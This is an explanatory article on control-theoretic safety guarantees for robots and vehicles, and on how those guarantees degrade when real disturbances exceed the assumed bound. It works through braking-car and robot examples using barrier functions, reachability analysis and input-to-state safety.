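# Safety guarantees under disturbances larger than the assumed bound

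## What a safety guarantee with a disturbance bound promises

Drones, walking robots and automated cars must avoid collisions and falls despite disturbances such as wind, shoves and uneven ground. Engineers can use control theory to prove mathematically that a machine will avoid such outcomes, but many of these proofs cover only disturbances within a limit the engineer chooses in advance, called the disturbance bound. Sometimes the bound is too small, and how much that matters depends on what the proof promised.

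The usual starting point is a differential equation,

ẋ = f(x, u, d).

The state x is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as position, speed and heading, and ẋ is its rate of change. The control action u is what the controller chooses, such as a braking force. The disturbance d is any influence the controller does not choose, including error in the model. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) includes in d everything about the real machine that its known equations leave out.

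The designer then specifies which states are acceptable, such as all positions short of a wall. These states form the constraint set. Some of them lead unavoidably to a violation. For example, a car one metre from a wall and heading towards it at 100 km/h will hit it within a few hundredths of a second. The proof therefore uses a smaller set, the certified set, which much of the literature calls the "safe set". It contains the states from which, according to the model, the system can provably stay within the constraints for every disturbance inside the bound. A safety certificate is a function or computation that identifies the certified set and the control actions that keep the system in it. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) computes this set for a vehicle on a race track without disturbances. The set shrinks away from the track edges as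 speed rises, because a faster vehicle needs more room to stop or turn.

In operation, the certificate is usually part of a safety filter. Another controller, perhaps a learned one, performs the task by proposing commands. The filter checks each command against the certificate, passes it on if it satisfies the certificate, and changes it if it does not. Wang and colleagues divide the filter into a monitor that checks the proposed command, a fallback policy (a controller known to keep the system in the certified set), and a rule for how the filter intervenes.

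### The conditional form

The guarantee is that if the state starts in the certified set and the disturbance d(t) lies within the bound D at every time t, the state never leaves the constraint set. Freire, Jafarpour and Nicotra (2026) pose the problem this way in *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions*, seeking a control signal that keeps the state within its constraints "in spite of any disturbance signal" with values in a fixed set. Some versions of the guarantee hold only for the next few seconds.

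The guarantee holds for every disturbance in D, however unlikely, including the one a malicious opponent would pick. It provides no information about disturbances outside D. Fisac and colleagues regard this dependence on the model as a fundamental limitation of every model-based safety analysis.

### A car braking before a wall

A car is at distance p from a wall and approaches it at speed v. It can brake at any rate u up to 5 m/s², and a disturbance d, say a tailwind or a slope, pushes it towards the wall at no more than d̄:

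ṗ = −v, v̇ = −u + d, with 0 ≤ u ≤ 5 and d ≤ d̄.

In the worst case the driver brakes fully and the push stays at d̄ all the way, so the car slows at 5 − d̄. It then needs v²/(2(5 − d̄)) metres to stop, and the certified set consists of the states with

p ≥ v²/(2(5 − d̄)).

At 10 m/s and d̄ = 1 m/s², that distance is 12.5 m. With no disturbance it would be 10 m, so the guarantee requires an extra 2.5 m of road. Once the car has stopped, the brakes hold it, since the 5 m/s² they can provide is more than the 1 m/s² disturbance bound.

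### Three ways to produce the guarantee

A control barrier function (CBF) is a function h of the state that is nonnegative on the certified set and negative outside it. The controller must keep ḣ ≥ −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, so h may fall quickly while it is large but may not fall at all when it reaches zero. Since d affects ḣ, the robust version requires the inequality to hold for every d in the bound. Freire and colleagues reduce these infinitely many requirements to one by inserting the worst contribution to ḣ that any disturbance in the bound can make, and the bound enters the condition through this term. For the car, h = p − v²/(2(5 − d̄)) works, and ḣ = −v + v(u − d)/(5 − d̄) is lowest at d = d̄. With d̄ = 1 m/s² and α(h) = h, in units of one per second, a filter enforcing this condition at 10 m/s does not change the task controller's command beyond 25 m,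 requires at least 2 m/s² of braking at 20 m, and requires the full 5 m/s² at 12.5 m.

Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability treats safety as a game in which the controller maximizes the smallest clearance along the whole future trajectory and the disturbance minimizes it. The bound determines which disturbances are allowed. The value V(x) is the clearance that results when both players play perfectly, and the certified set is where V ≥ 0. In the car example, the controller's best move is to brake fully and the disturbance's is to push fully, which gives V = 7.5 m from 20 m at 10 m/s. This happens to equal h. Fisac and colleagues build a filter from V that leaves the task controller unrestricted while V is positive and applies the fallback policy when V reaches zero. The method finds the largest possible certified set, but it requires computation over a grid of all states. Gould, Zhang and colleagues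 (2026) report in *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* that this took over 38 hours on a powerful machine for a racecar model with only three state variables.

Robust model predictive control (robust MPC) optimises a short plan, carries out the first step, measures the state and plans again, rather than relying on a function prepared in advance. The plan leaves out disturbances, so the method surrounds it with a tube wide enough to hold every deviation that disturbances within the bound could cause, and moves the constraints inward by the tube's width. In *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Benders, Ferranti and Köhler, 2025), the tube's size after time τ is (w̄/ρ)(1 − e^(−ρτ)), where w̄ is the worst-case disturbance and ρ is the rate at which feedback shrinks errors, so doubling the bound doubles the tube's size. For example, *Region of Attraction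 Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) sets the worst-case disturbance at 0.075 volts on the control input of a two-wheeled balancing robot.

The plan must also end somewhere safe, because the optimiser looks only a few seconds ahead. Suppose the car plans full braking from 12.5 m, and the plan predicts a stop after 2 seconds, 2.5 m short of the wall. Under the worst permitted push, the real car would then be 2 m further on and still moving at 2 m/s, with exactly the half metre it needs to stop. A correctly chosen end condition gives recursive feasibility, which means that if the first planning problem has a solution, so does every later one. Without it, as Benders and colleagues point out, the optimiser may at some point find no plan, leaving the robot with no known action to take. *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (Leeman, Köhler and Zeilinger, 2025)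 proves for its method that, from a feasible start, planning never fails and the constraints hold for every disturbance in the set. If a disturbance carries the real state out of the tube, the proof no longer guarantees either result.

### How the bound can be wrong

The disturbance may stay above the bound. If the push on the car is 2 m/s² for the whole stop, the car needs 16.7 m, but a filter built for d̄ = 1 begins full braking at 12.5 m. Fisac and colleagues deliberately created this kind of error by aiming a fan at a small quadrotor that had not encountered one before. The airflow could force the quadrotor to the ground even under a robust safety policy.

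The disturbance may also be brief and much larger than the bound. Suppose something hits the car from behind and pushes it at 20 m/s² for a tenth of a second, just as it starts braking fully from 10 m/s with 12.5 m left. It now needs about 14.3 m to stop. The blow adds only 2 m/s of speed, less than the 2.5 m/s that a steady, permitted push of 1 m/s² adds over a complete stop. But the bound limits the push at each instant, and the blow is 20 times that limit. *LEAP-CBF* (Yu and Fan, 2026) simulated a system with the same equations as the car and gave it short peaks above the assumed bound. HJ filters failed to prevent collisions under either of the two bounds tested.

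The disturbance may also act in a way the model has no term for. Suppose the "wall" is the back of a lorry reversing at 1 m/s. The true equation is then ṗ = −v − 1, but d appears only in the equation for v̇. Even with no push, the car stops after 2 seconds with half a metre to spare, and the lorry reaches it half a second later. Raising d̄ would make the car stop further away, but this would only delay the collision, so the model needs another term in the equation for ṗ.

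Researchers acknowledge many of these limits in their own results. Gould and colleagues wrote a planner that samples many control sequences, computes a box for each one containing every state that disturbances within the bound could produce, and keeps the sequences whose boxes stay on the track. Their theorem shows that these sequences are safe, assuming that the size of the disturbances and the mechanism by which they act are specified correctly. They list both assumptions as limitations and write that if either is wrong, the computed set "no longer accurately represents which control sequences are safe to apply". *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026), which applies barrier conditions to the output of a language model, lists similar limits. Its guarantee covers only disturbances that enter through the same channel as the control, and only up to a computed size.

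### Losing the proof without losing the car

A machine may still be safe when a disturbance exceeds its bound, because the guarantee covers only disturbances within the bound and doesn't imply that larger ones cause failure. A car that starts braking at 20 m stops 3.3 m short of the wall under a steady push of 2 m/s², twice what its certificate allows for. The effect of a disturbance also depends on when it arrives. The blow at 12.5 m makes the car hit the wall, but if the same blow arrives 2 seconds later, when an otherwise undisturbed car has just stopped, the car lurches about 30 cm and comes to rest 2.2 m from the wall.

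*BRACE* (2026), a paper on navigation under unknown disturbances, defines a threshold disturbance size for systems with limited actuators. Above it, no available control satisfies the CBF condition for at least one combination of state and disturbance direction, though some control may still satisfy it for others. With the car's h and d̄ = 1, the threshold is 1 m/s², and the condition first fails at the edge of the certified set. At 20 m and 10 m/s, full braking satisfies the condition against any push up to 4 m/s². This holds only for that moment, and a sustained push of 4 m/s² would still put the car into the wall.

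Fisac and colleagues prove that safety can be guaranteed even if the bound is wrong at some states. They treat the disturbance as a fixed but unknown function of the state. If the bound is correct at every state where V equals some nonnegative number, then the fallback policy keeps V at or above that number whenever it starts there. For example, if the push on the car is within the 1 m/s² bound at every state where the worst-case stopping point is exactly 5 m clear of the wall, then stronger pushes are harmless wherever that clearance is more than 5 m. However, nobody knows beforehand which number works, or whether any does.

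Gould and colleagues also tested a planner that ignores disturbances, and so has no guarantee, in 540 simulated races with disturbances added. It crashed in 141 and finished only 44. The others stalled, and a stalled car has few chances to crash. The planner with reachable boxes finished 504 and crashed in 26, and in 25 of those it started so close to the edge of the track that it never found a safe control. But the simulation gave that planner a valid bound, so these runs don't test what happens when the bound is wrong. On a real model car, where nothing ensures that the bound is valid, it drove more than 35 laps without a collision. Gould and colleagues take this as validating their choice of disturbance model. It is some evidence, but a bound that was too small would have produced the same result if no large disturbance came at a bad moment.

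## Choosing the bound

A designer who worries that the disturbance bound is too small can choose a larger one, but this shrinks the certified set. For the braking car, the certified distance v²/(2(5 − d̄)) grows increasingly fast as d̄ approaches the full braking deceleration of 5 m/s².

| Bound d̄ (m/s²) | Certified distance at 10 m/s (m) | Highest certified speed 20 m from the wall (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
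| 0 | 10 | 14.1 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 12.6 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 25 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 50 | 6.3 |
| 5 | none | 0 |

Raising the bound from 3 to 4 m/s² adds ten times as much stopping distance as raising it from 0 to 1 m/s². At a bound of 5 m/s², the brakes can only cancel the worst-case push, so no distance is enough to stop a moving car. A higher bound also lowers the permitted speed. Twenty metres from the wall, a car certified for 4 m/s² may go only half as fast as one certified for 1 m/s².

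The margin that a bound requires can also grow with the time the certificate covers. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability* (Muenprasitivej and Aksaray, 2026) plans routes for a wheeled robot that must always be able to retreat to a safe region. It simulates the retreat without disturbances and requires the simulated path to clear every obstacle by a margin of d̄t + ½v_max d̄_θ t² at time t, where d̄ bounds the robot's drift, d̄_θ bounds the error in its turning rate, and v_max is its top speed. With a top speed of 1 m/s, a drift of 0.1 m/s and a turning error of 0.1 radians per second, the margin is 0.15 m after one second and 1.75 m after five. It grows this quickly because the robot replays a fixed series of commands without correcting its drift.

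So the designer needs a basis for choosing the bound. The four common ones all involve assumptions about situations nobody has observed yet.

### Physical limits

The designer can set the bound by adding up the largest disturbances that physics and the operating rules allow. On roads with gradients below 10%, gravity accelerates the car by at most about 1 m/s². If rain can reduce full braking from 5 to 3 m/s², the missing 2 m/s² also counts as a disturbance, because d includes model error. The sum is d̄ = 3 m/s², which gives a certified distance of 25 m.

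This approach needs no recorded disturbances and covers untested conditions, if the list of influences is complete and the car stays within the operating rules. The bound does not cover a blow from behind unless the designer thought of it. The approach can be very cautious, because it combines the steepest slope with the wettest road even if the car never meets both at once.

Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, provide some evidence of how much harder this caution can make it to certify a system. They tried to compute certified sets for ten simulated systems using two methods, one that accounted for every disturbance in the permitted range and one that used a finite random sample of disturbances. The worst-case method found a certified set for three systems and the sampling method for seven,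 though the sampling method gives a weaker guarantee that holds only with some probability and for a limited number of steps.

In one system, the disturbance could lie anywhere between −0.6 and 0.6, but its standard deviation was only about 0.09. The worst-case method certified 45% of the constraint set, while the sampling method certified 65% with an allowed failure probability of 1% per step. In another system, the disturbance limit was nearly seven standard deviations from the mean. The worst-case method certified none of the constraint set, while the sampling method certified 73% with an allowed failure probability of 10% per step.

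Some of this difference may come from the search for a certificate. Both methods search only polynomials of a chosen degree, so they can miss a certificate that exists. In the first of these systems, the worst-case method found none at degrees 4 and 6 but reached 45% at degree 8. Sampling also helps less when extreme disturbances are common. For a jet-engine model whose disturbance was equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, neither method found a certified set.

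### The largest error on record

Recorded data usually give a smaller bound. The designer runs the machine, compares each measured step with the model's prediction, and takes the largest of these differences, called residuals, as the bound. Gruber and Althoff's *Scalable Robust Safety Filter with Unknown Disturbance Set* fits the model and the bound together. It looks for a linear model and a disturbance set that together can reproduce every recorded step, and chooses the pair with the smallest set. This can give a tighter bound than fitting the model first, because the model with the smallest average error may not have the smallest worst error.

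The smallest set that fits the data has no margin for disturbances larger than those recorded. The method therefore assumes that the recording contains the worst disturbance the machine will meet, an assumption that Gruber and Althoff themselves call unrealistic.

The largest recorded disturbance is an unreliable bound even if conditions never change. Suppose the designer records 1,000 pushes on a car and sets the bound at the largest, and the next 1,000 pushes come independently from the same distribution. The largest of all 2,000 is as likely to be among the new pushes as among the recorded ones, so there is a 50% chance that at least one new push will exceed the bound. To reduce that chance to 10%, the designer must record nine times as many pushes as the car will later meet.

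Some engineers multiply the largest residual by a safety factor. If the largest recorded push is 1 m/s², a factor of 1.5 gives a certified distance of 14.3 m at 10 m/s, and a factor of 2 gives 16.7 m. With a factor of 5, no distance can be certified. Gruber and Althoff object that it is unclear how to choose a factor that ensures safety indefinitely without being too cautious. Their own filter keeps the tight set, and when a new measurement falls outside that set, the filter recomputes the model, the certified set and the fallback policy. Fisac and colleagues also update their bound from flight data, with a statistical method called a Gaussian process. Such an update can restore the guarantee for the future, but only after a disturbance has already broken it.

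### A bound that holds with some probability

The designer can instead choose a bound that covers, say, 99.7% of disturbances and accept that the rest may exceed it. This bound depends heavily on how much the designer knows about the distribution. Suppose the push on the car has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s². If it follows a bell curve, 99.7% of pushes are below 0.82 m/s², and the certified distance at 10 m/s is 12 m. If the designer knows only the mean and standard deviation, Cantelli's inequality gives a bound of 5.5 m/s². This bound holds for every distribution with that mean and standard deviation, but it is more than the brakes can provide.

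Even if the 99.7% figure is correct, it applies only to a single step. If the steps are independent, the probability that 1,000 steps all stay within the bound is 0.997^1000, or about 5%. A controller that runs 100 times a second takes 1,000 steps in ten seconds. For a 95% chance of staying within the bound for those ten seconds, the bound must cover 99.995% of disturbances at each step.

Real gusts and slopes last longer than one step. If excesses come in bursts of ten steps, a 1,000-step run contains 0.3 bursts on average, and about 74% of runs contain none. However, each burst lasts ten times as long as a one-step excess, so the runs that contain one are more dangerous.

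Wu and colleagues give a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee that depends on the number of steps, k. With confidence at least 1 − δ, a system that starts anywhere in the certified set stays there for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^k. Here ε is the allowed probability of failure at each step, and δ is the allowed probability that the recorded sample was misleading.

To obtain this guarantee, they search for a barrier function with m adjustable coefficients that satisfies the barrier condition for every sampled disturbance. The function must be linear in these coefficients, and the number of samples must be at least

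(2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m).

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the probability of staying safe for five steps is at least 95.1%, with 99.9% confidence. This guarantee requires about 4,400 samples for a full polynomial of degree 4 in two variables, which has 15 coefficients. For 1,000 steps, the same certificate guarantees a probability of only 0.004%. Guaranteeing 95% for 1,000 steps would require about 850,000 samples.

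A larger ε gives a larger certified set, but the guarantee soon becomes useless. In the same system, the sampling method certified 65% of the constraint set at ε = 0.01 and 86% at ε = 0.5, but the guarantee for five steps at ε = 0.5 is about 3%.

The guarantee extends to unrecorded disturbances only if they come independently from the same distribution as the sample, so a sample from calm days supports no conclusion about storms. Wu and colleagues also assume that the designer knows exactly how each disturbance affects the system.

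Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, derive a similar multi-step guarantee for controllers that use CBFs. They consider only a limited number of steps because, if disturbances can be arbitrarily large, the state eventually leaves the safe set with probability 1. They give several conditions that a safety filter can enforce, based on the disturbance's mean, its mean and variance, or recorded samples.

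The paper's simulations allowed a failure probability of 10% per step over 20 steps, which guarantees success in only 12% of runs. All the methods did far better. The paper attributes the difference partly to limited knowledge of the distribution and partly to a proof that considers each step separately. The simulations also showed a trade-off like the one in the braking example, in which methods with fewer violations generally ran out of valid control actions at smaller disturbances. This happened at a standard deviation of 0.03 for the condition based on the mean and 0.21 for one of the sample-based conditions.

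They then tested the approach on a Unitree GO2, a four-legged robot. It had to walk along a course 3 m long at about 1 m/s while staying within half a metre of the centre line. The course included a wooden ramp that sloped sideways and had slippery plates on it. Mestres and colleagues recorded disturbances over 5,000 steps of the controller on this course and compared three controllers:

- One had no safety filter, and the robot consistently left the permitted strip.
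- Another had a CBF filter that assumed zero disturbance, and it consistently failed too.
- The last had a filter that averaged the barrier condition over the recorded disturbances and added a margin for sampling error. It succeeded in four of five runs.

This is reasonable evidence that accounting for the recorded disturbances helped on this ramp, but five runs can't establish how reliable the filter is. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 28% to 99.5%. Even if all five runs had succeeded, the interval would extend down to 48%. Ruling out rates below 99% in this way would take about 370 runs without a failure.

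The runs were also a weak test of the theoretical guarantee, because with the simulation's settings, the guaranteed success rate for a three-second walk of 30 steps is only about 4%. The runs don't show how the filter would perform elsewhere either, because the disturbance data came from the same course. The theory assumes one disturbance distribution for all places and times, but slipping probably depends on where the robot steps and how it moves.

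### How fast the model error can change

Model error usually depends on the state and the command, so data from slow driving may reveal little about fast driving. The designer can bound the error where there is no data by using a Lipschitz bound, which limits how much the error can change as the state and command change. Suppose tests at 10 m/s show an unmodelled acceleration of 0.5 m/s², and the designer knows that it changes by at most 0.1 m/s² for every 1 m/s change in speed. The unmodelled acceleration is then at most 1 m/s² at 15 m/s and at most 2.5 m/s² at 30 m/s. The disturbance bound grows with distance from the data, and the designer must assume that the limit on the rate of change also holds where there are no measurements.

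Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* that data alone cannot replace an assumption of this general kind. They study a fixed sequence of commands, such as a short batch of actions from a learned policy. Before the robot runs the sequence, a program called a certifier must decide whether it is safe. The certifier has a model and a few measurements, each showing how the real system moved in one step. It computes a tube that should contain the real path.

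Their theorem is a trilemma. If the planned path passes through a region without data, no deterministic certifier can have all of these properties:

- The tube contains the path of every system that fits the data.
- The tube has a finite width.
- The certifier assumes nothing about the model error away from the data.

The proof constructs two systems that fit the same data. It starts with a smooth model error that agrees with every measurement. At some step on the path this error produces, the combination of state and command has no measurement near it. The proof places a ball around this point, small enough to contain no data and no other step of the path. Inside the ball, one system adds a bump of height a to the model error, and the other subtracts the same bump.

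The two systems differ only inside the ball, so both fit all the measurements. The certifier receives the same input for both and must give the same answer. The two paths are identical until they reach the ball, and one step later they are 2a apart, so a tube that contains both must have a half-width of at least a in the direction of the bump. Since a can be arbitrarily large, no finite tube is wide enough, and the certifier must either decline or return a tube of infinite width.

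For example, suppose engineers have tested a car's brakes at 5 and 15 m/s, and the plan takes the car through 10 m/s. The brakes might fail near 10 m/s or grip unusually hard there, and the test results would be the same in either case.

This first result is close to common sense, since few engineers would expect arbitrary jumps between measurements. Huang and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem for model errors of limited size and smoothness. Under these limits, a bump cannot be both very tall and very narrow, but a small one may still fit between measurements. The tube then needs a minimum width, which depends on how much the rest of the motion magnifies a small difference. For small gaps in the data, the bump's maximum height shrinks with the square of the gap's radius. Measurements therefore reduce this uncertainty when taken near the planned path, but may not help elsewhere.

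Their own certifier, ForeReach, gives up the third property. It must be given, in advance, Lipschitz bounds on how fast each component of the model error changes with each state and command variable throughout a stated region. It also needs a bound on measurement noise. The Lipschitz bounds can't come from the few measurements, but they could come from, for example, known equations whose parameters lie within known intervals.

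ForeReach uses each measurement to calculate a range for the model error at a new point, keeps the values that lie in all of these ranges, and uses them to compute the tube step by step. It declines to certify a plan for any of three reasons:

- Two measurements differ by more than the Lipschitz and noise bounds allow, so at least one of the supplied bounds is wrong.
- The tube leaves the region where the Lipschitz bounds apply, or the program can't find a finite limit on the model's nonlinearity.
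- The tube is too wide to rule out a collision with an obstacle.

Huang and colleagues tested ForeReach on a simulated point mass and on a "dynamic bicycle", a vehicle model with six state variables. Some plans followed a corridor that contained measurements, and others went into regions without nearby data. One comparison method, global calibration, fits a single error bound to all the measurements and applies it everywhere, much like the largest-residual method.

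For the point mass, global calibration certified every plan that went outside the data. Its tubes contained none of the real paths, and half of its certificates were for unsafe plans. ForeReach certified none of the plans outside the data and 99.8% of the safe plans in the corridor. However, ForeReach also rejects safe plans that the data don't support.

For the dynamic bicycle, more data made global calibration worse. The share of real paths outside the data that its tubes contained fell from 42% with 25 measurements to 4.5% with 400. The new measurements came from the corridor, so they narrowed the tube without adding information about other regions. With them, the share of safe corridor plans that ForeReach certified rose from 49% to 98%. It again certified no plans outside the data, because about 95% of them left the region where the Lipschitz bounds applied and the tubes for the rest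 were too wide.

Plans from a learned policy gave similar results. ForeReach declined about 5% of plans in the quarter closest to the data and 96% in the quarter farthest away. When Huang and colleagues placed the same 400 measurements in the regions that the policy visited, the share of safe plans that ForeReach certified rose from 70% to 97%. If tests are limited, it is therefore better to run them where the machine will operate.

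ForeReach can still fail if its Lipschitz bound is wrong. In one test, the researchers supplied a bound about 32 times too small, and the measurements didn't contradict it. With noiseless measurements, ForeReach certified a plan that ran into the obstacle. With noisy measurements, the tube happened to become wide enough that ForeReach declined to certify a plan. When the researchers halved the bound again, the consistency check detected the error in only 9 of 140 test conditions. A finite number of measurements can't show that a Lipschitz bound is right everywhere, so the designer must justify it from knowledge of the machine. That knowledge may be incomplete, which is also a risk when setting physical limits.

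## Calculating the loss of safety beyond the bound

A real disturbance may exceed the assumed bound, however the designer chose it, so the designer needs to know how much safety the machine would then lose. Suppose a robot must not cross a line on the floor. If a disturbance 10% above the bound carries it at most a centimetre too far, the designer can move the line back by a centimetre. Moving the line does not help if the same excess can carry the robot any distance.

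### Input-to-state safety

A system has input-to-state safety (ISSf) if a disturbance of size δ can push the state out of the safe set only by an amount that depends on δ. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) defines this property using a CBF h, which is nonnegative on the safe set. If the disturbance never exceeds δ, a state that starts with h ≥ −γ(δ) must keep h ≥ −γ(δ) forever, where γ(0) = 0 and γ increases with δ.

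A controller that is safe without disturbances may let the state move arbitrarily far out of the safe set when there is a disturbance. Kolathaya and Ames give the example ẋ = −x + x²u, where x must not rise above 2. With u = 0, the system is safe because x shrinks towards zero. But adding a constant disturbance of 1 to u makes x grow from 2 to infinity in about 0.7 units of time. The disturbance is multiplied by x², so its effect grows as x moves further out of the safe set.

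The solution is to make the filter push back harder where the disturbance has more influence. Suppose the disturbance adds directly to the control action, so that ẋ = f(x) + g(x)(u + d). Then

ḣ = L_f h + L_g h u + L_g h d.

Here L_f h is the rate at which h would change without any control, and L_g h is the change in that rate for each unit of control. Since d enters together with u, L_g h also measures the disturbance's influence on h. The filter enforces

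L_f h + L_g h u ≥ −αh + |L_g h|²/ε,

where α and ε are positive constants that the designer chooses. The last term is the extra margin for disturbances. A disturbance of size δ lowers ḣ by at most |L_g h|δ, so

ḣ ≥ −αh + |L_g h|²/ε − |L_g h|δ.

Completing the square turns the last two terms into

(|L_g h|/√ε − √ε δ/2)² − εδ²/4.

The squared term is never negative, so ḣ ≥ −αh − εδ²/4. When h reaches −εδ²/(4α), the right-hand side is zero and h can't fall any further. A system that starts in the safe set therefore always satisfies

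h ≥ −εδ²/(4α).

The filter contains no disturbance bound. The designer chooses ε, and the formula gives the maximum loss for a disturbance of any size. Doubling the disturbance quadruples this maximum loss, and halving ε halves the loss. In the example from Kolathaya and Ames, with ε and α both equal to 1, a disturbance of 1 can raise x to at most 2.25.

### A robot near a line

Suppose a robot is x metres from a line that it must not cross. The controller sets its speed u away from the line, and a disturbance d, such as a slipping wheel, changes that speed:

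ẋ = u + d.

With h = x, L_g h is 1 everywhere. If α is 1 per second and 1/ε is 0.2 m/s, the filter enforces u ≥ −x + 0.2. In the worst case, the task controller always commands the robot to cross the line, so the filter commands exactly −x + 0.2, while the disturbance pushes the robot towards the line at speed δ. The robot then settles at x = 0.2 − δ.

| Disturbance δ (m/s) | Actual worst distance past the line (m) | Distance from the formula (m) |
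|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The formula gives the exact loss of safety for a disturbance of 0.4 m/s, because the squared term that the derivation drops is zero there. It overestimates the loss for smaller and larger disturbances.

These distances apply to sustained disturbances. A push of 0.8 m/s for a tenth of a second carries the robot only about 6 cm over the line, so some guarantees bound a disturbance's cumulative effect instead of its size.

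For this robot, the ISSf filter is identical to a robust CBF filter with a disturbance bound of 0.2 m/s. The ISSf analysis also gives the losses beyond that bound and the extra distance from the line needed to reduce them. Without any disturbance, the filter stops the robot 0.2 m before the line. Halving ε reduces the actual loss under a 0.8 m/s disturbance from 0.6 to 0.4 m, but the undisturbed robot must then stay 0.4 m from the line.

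### A tighter estimate

In *Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee Safety under Uncertainty*, Alan, Molnar and colleagues (2023) calculate the loss without dropping the squared term. They choose a number h* and check whether h can fall below it. It can't if, wherever h = h*, the filter's extra margin minus the worst effect of the disturbance is at least αh*. They call the function h − h* a parameterized barrier function.

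For the robot, the condition is 0.2 − δ ≥ h*, so the largest possible h* is 0.2 − δ, which is exactly the robot's worst position. This value can also be positive. Under a disturbance of 0.1 m/s, a robot that starts at least 0.1 m from the line stays at least 0.1 m from it, whereas the ISSf formula allows it to cross the line by about a centimetre.

The paper also gives a ready-made formula for ISSf filters, but it holds only when the disturbance is small enough compared with 1/ε. For the robot, it holds for disturbances up to 0.4 m/s. At 0.8 m/s, the designer has to check the general condition directly, which gives the exact loss of 0.6 m.

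The same approach applies when the designer of a robust CBF filter assumes too small a bound. Alan and colleagues simulated an inverted pendulum with a 2 kg mass on a 1 m rod and a horizontal force of up to 2 N. The safe set was an ellipse of angles and angular speeds. With a filter designed for half the true maximum force, the pendulum left this ellipse but stayed within the larger set that the theory guarantees. With the paper's parameters, that set is an ellipse about 29% larger in every direction. With a filter designed for twice the true maximum force, the guaranteed ellipse was about 19% smaller than the original, so the filter was more restrictive than necessary.

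### Reducing the cost of the margin

A constant ε adds the same margin everywhere, even far from danger. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, instead let ε depend on h, using ε₀e^(λh), which is small near the edge of the safe set and large well inside it. A large ε means a small margin, so the filter interferes less when the system is far from the edge. The guarantee still holds if ε never decreases as h increases, and the value of ε at the edge of the enlarged set determines the loss.

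For the robot near the line, ε₀ = 5 s/m and λ = 5 per metre give the same margin of 0.2 m/s at the line as before. Without a disturbance, the robot can now rest 0.11 m from the line instead of 0.2 m. With a disturbance of 0.8 m/s, its actual loss falls from 0.6 m to 0.21 m, because ε keeps shrinking after the robot crosses the line.

Alan and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated heavy truck following another vehicle. The filter used a simple model of distance and speed, while the simulation included the engine, gearbox, tyres and brakes. Differences between the model and the simulation, including delays, counted as the disturbance. The vehicle in front followed a recorded emergency stop from 15 m/s, braking at up to 8 m/s².

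The truck avoided a crash even with an ordinary CBF controller, but h became negative, meaning the truck came closer than its safe distance. A constant ε of 2.5 still let h become negative. A constant ε of 1.5 kept it positive, but the truck left long gaps even at constant speed, and other drivers would probably cut in. The variable ε kept h positive without the long gaps.

With the settings used for the variable ε, the extra term requires about 230 m/s² of braking at the edge of the safe set when both vehicles are traveling at 15 m/s. The paper limits the truck's braking to 6 m/s². The simulated truck stayed safe anyway, but the theorem assumes that the controller can apply any action, so it does not cover a truck with this braking limit.

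### When the brakes are already at their limit

To hold the robot still against a push of 0.8 m/s, the controller must command 0.8 m/s in the other direction, whatever the value of ε. If the robot's top speed is 0.5 m/s, it moves across the line at 0.3 m/s for as long as the push lasts. With the original constant ε, the loss grows gradually to 0.3 m as the disturbance rises to 0.5 m/s, and has no limit for disturbances above that speed.

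The braking car has no reserve even at its bound. At 10 m/s with d̄ = 1 m/s², it must already brake fully at the edge of the certified set, 12.5 m from the wall. If the car meets a constant push d above 1 m/s² from this point on, it slows at only 5 − d and reaches the wall at

10·√((d − 1)/4) m/s.

| Constant push d (m/s²) | Impact speed (m/s) | Share of the original kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|
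| 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.5% |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 5.0 | 25% |

Any push above the bound makes the car hit the wall, and the impact speed rises steeply at first. A push 1% above the bound causes an impact at 0.5 m/s, and one 10% above it leaves the car with 16% of its original speed at impact. The kinetic energy at impact rises only in proportion to the excess, so a slightly underestimated push causes a mild collision.

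The loss also depends on more than the disturbance. Under full braking,

ḣ = −v(d − 1)/4,

so when d is above 1 m/s², h falls for as long as the car moves, however low it already is. If the wall were only a painted line, a car that began braking at the edge at 10 m/s would stop 4.2 m beyond it under a push of 2 m/s². At 20 m/s, it would stop 16.7 m beyond. The car can start at any speed, so no function of δ alone can limit the loss, and the car does not have input-to-state safety on its certified set.

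The main assumption that fails is sufficient control authority. The ISSf theorem requires that at every state, including those outside the safe set, some available action satisfies the filter's condition. When h is negative, the term −αh is positive, so the controller must make h increase. For example, at 10 m/s with 11.5 m left, the car's robust CBF filter with α = 1 requires 5.4 m/s² of braking, which is more than the brakes can provide.

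This problem comes from making the certified set as large as possible. If the brakes had spare force at the edge of the set, the designer could have moved the edge closer to the wall. The designer can keep a reserve by certifying the car as if its brakes provided only 4 m/s². The certified distance at 10 m/s then rises from 12.5 to 16.7 m, and full braking can stop the car in time under a push of 2 m/s². But this reserve takes as much road as raising the assumed bound to 2 m/s², which also requires 16.7 m.

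Even with enough braking, the theorem would not cover every disturbance, because its derivation assumes that the disturbance enters through the same channel as the control. Such a disturbance cannot affect h where the control has no influence on it. The reversing lorry breaks this assumption because h keeps falling after the car has stopped, when its brakes can no longer affect h.

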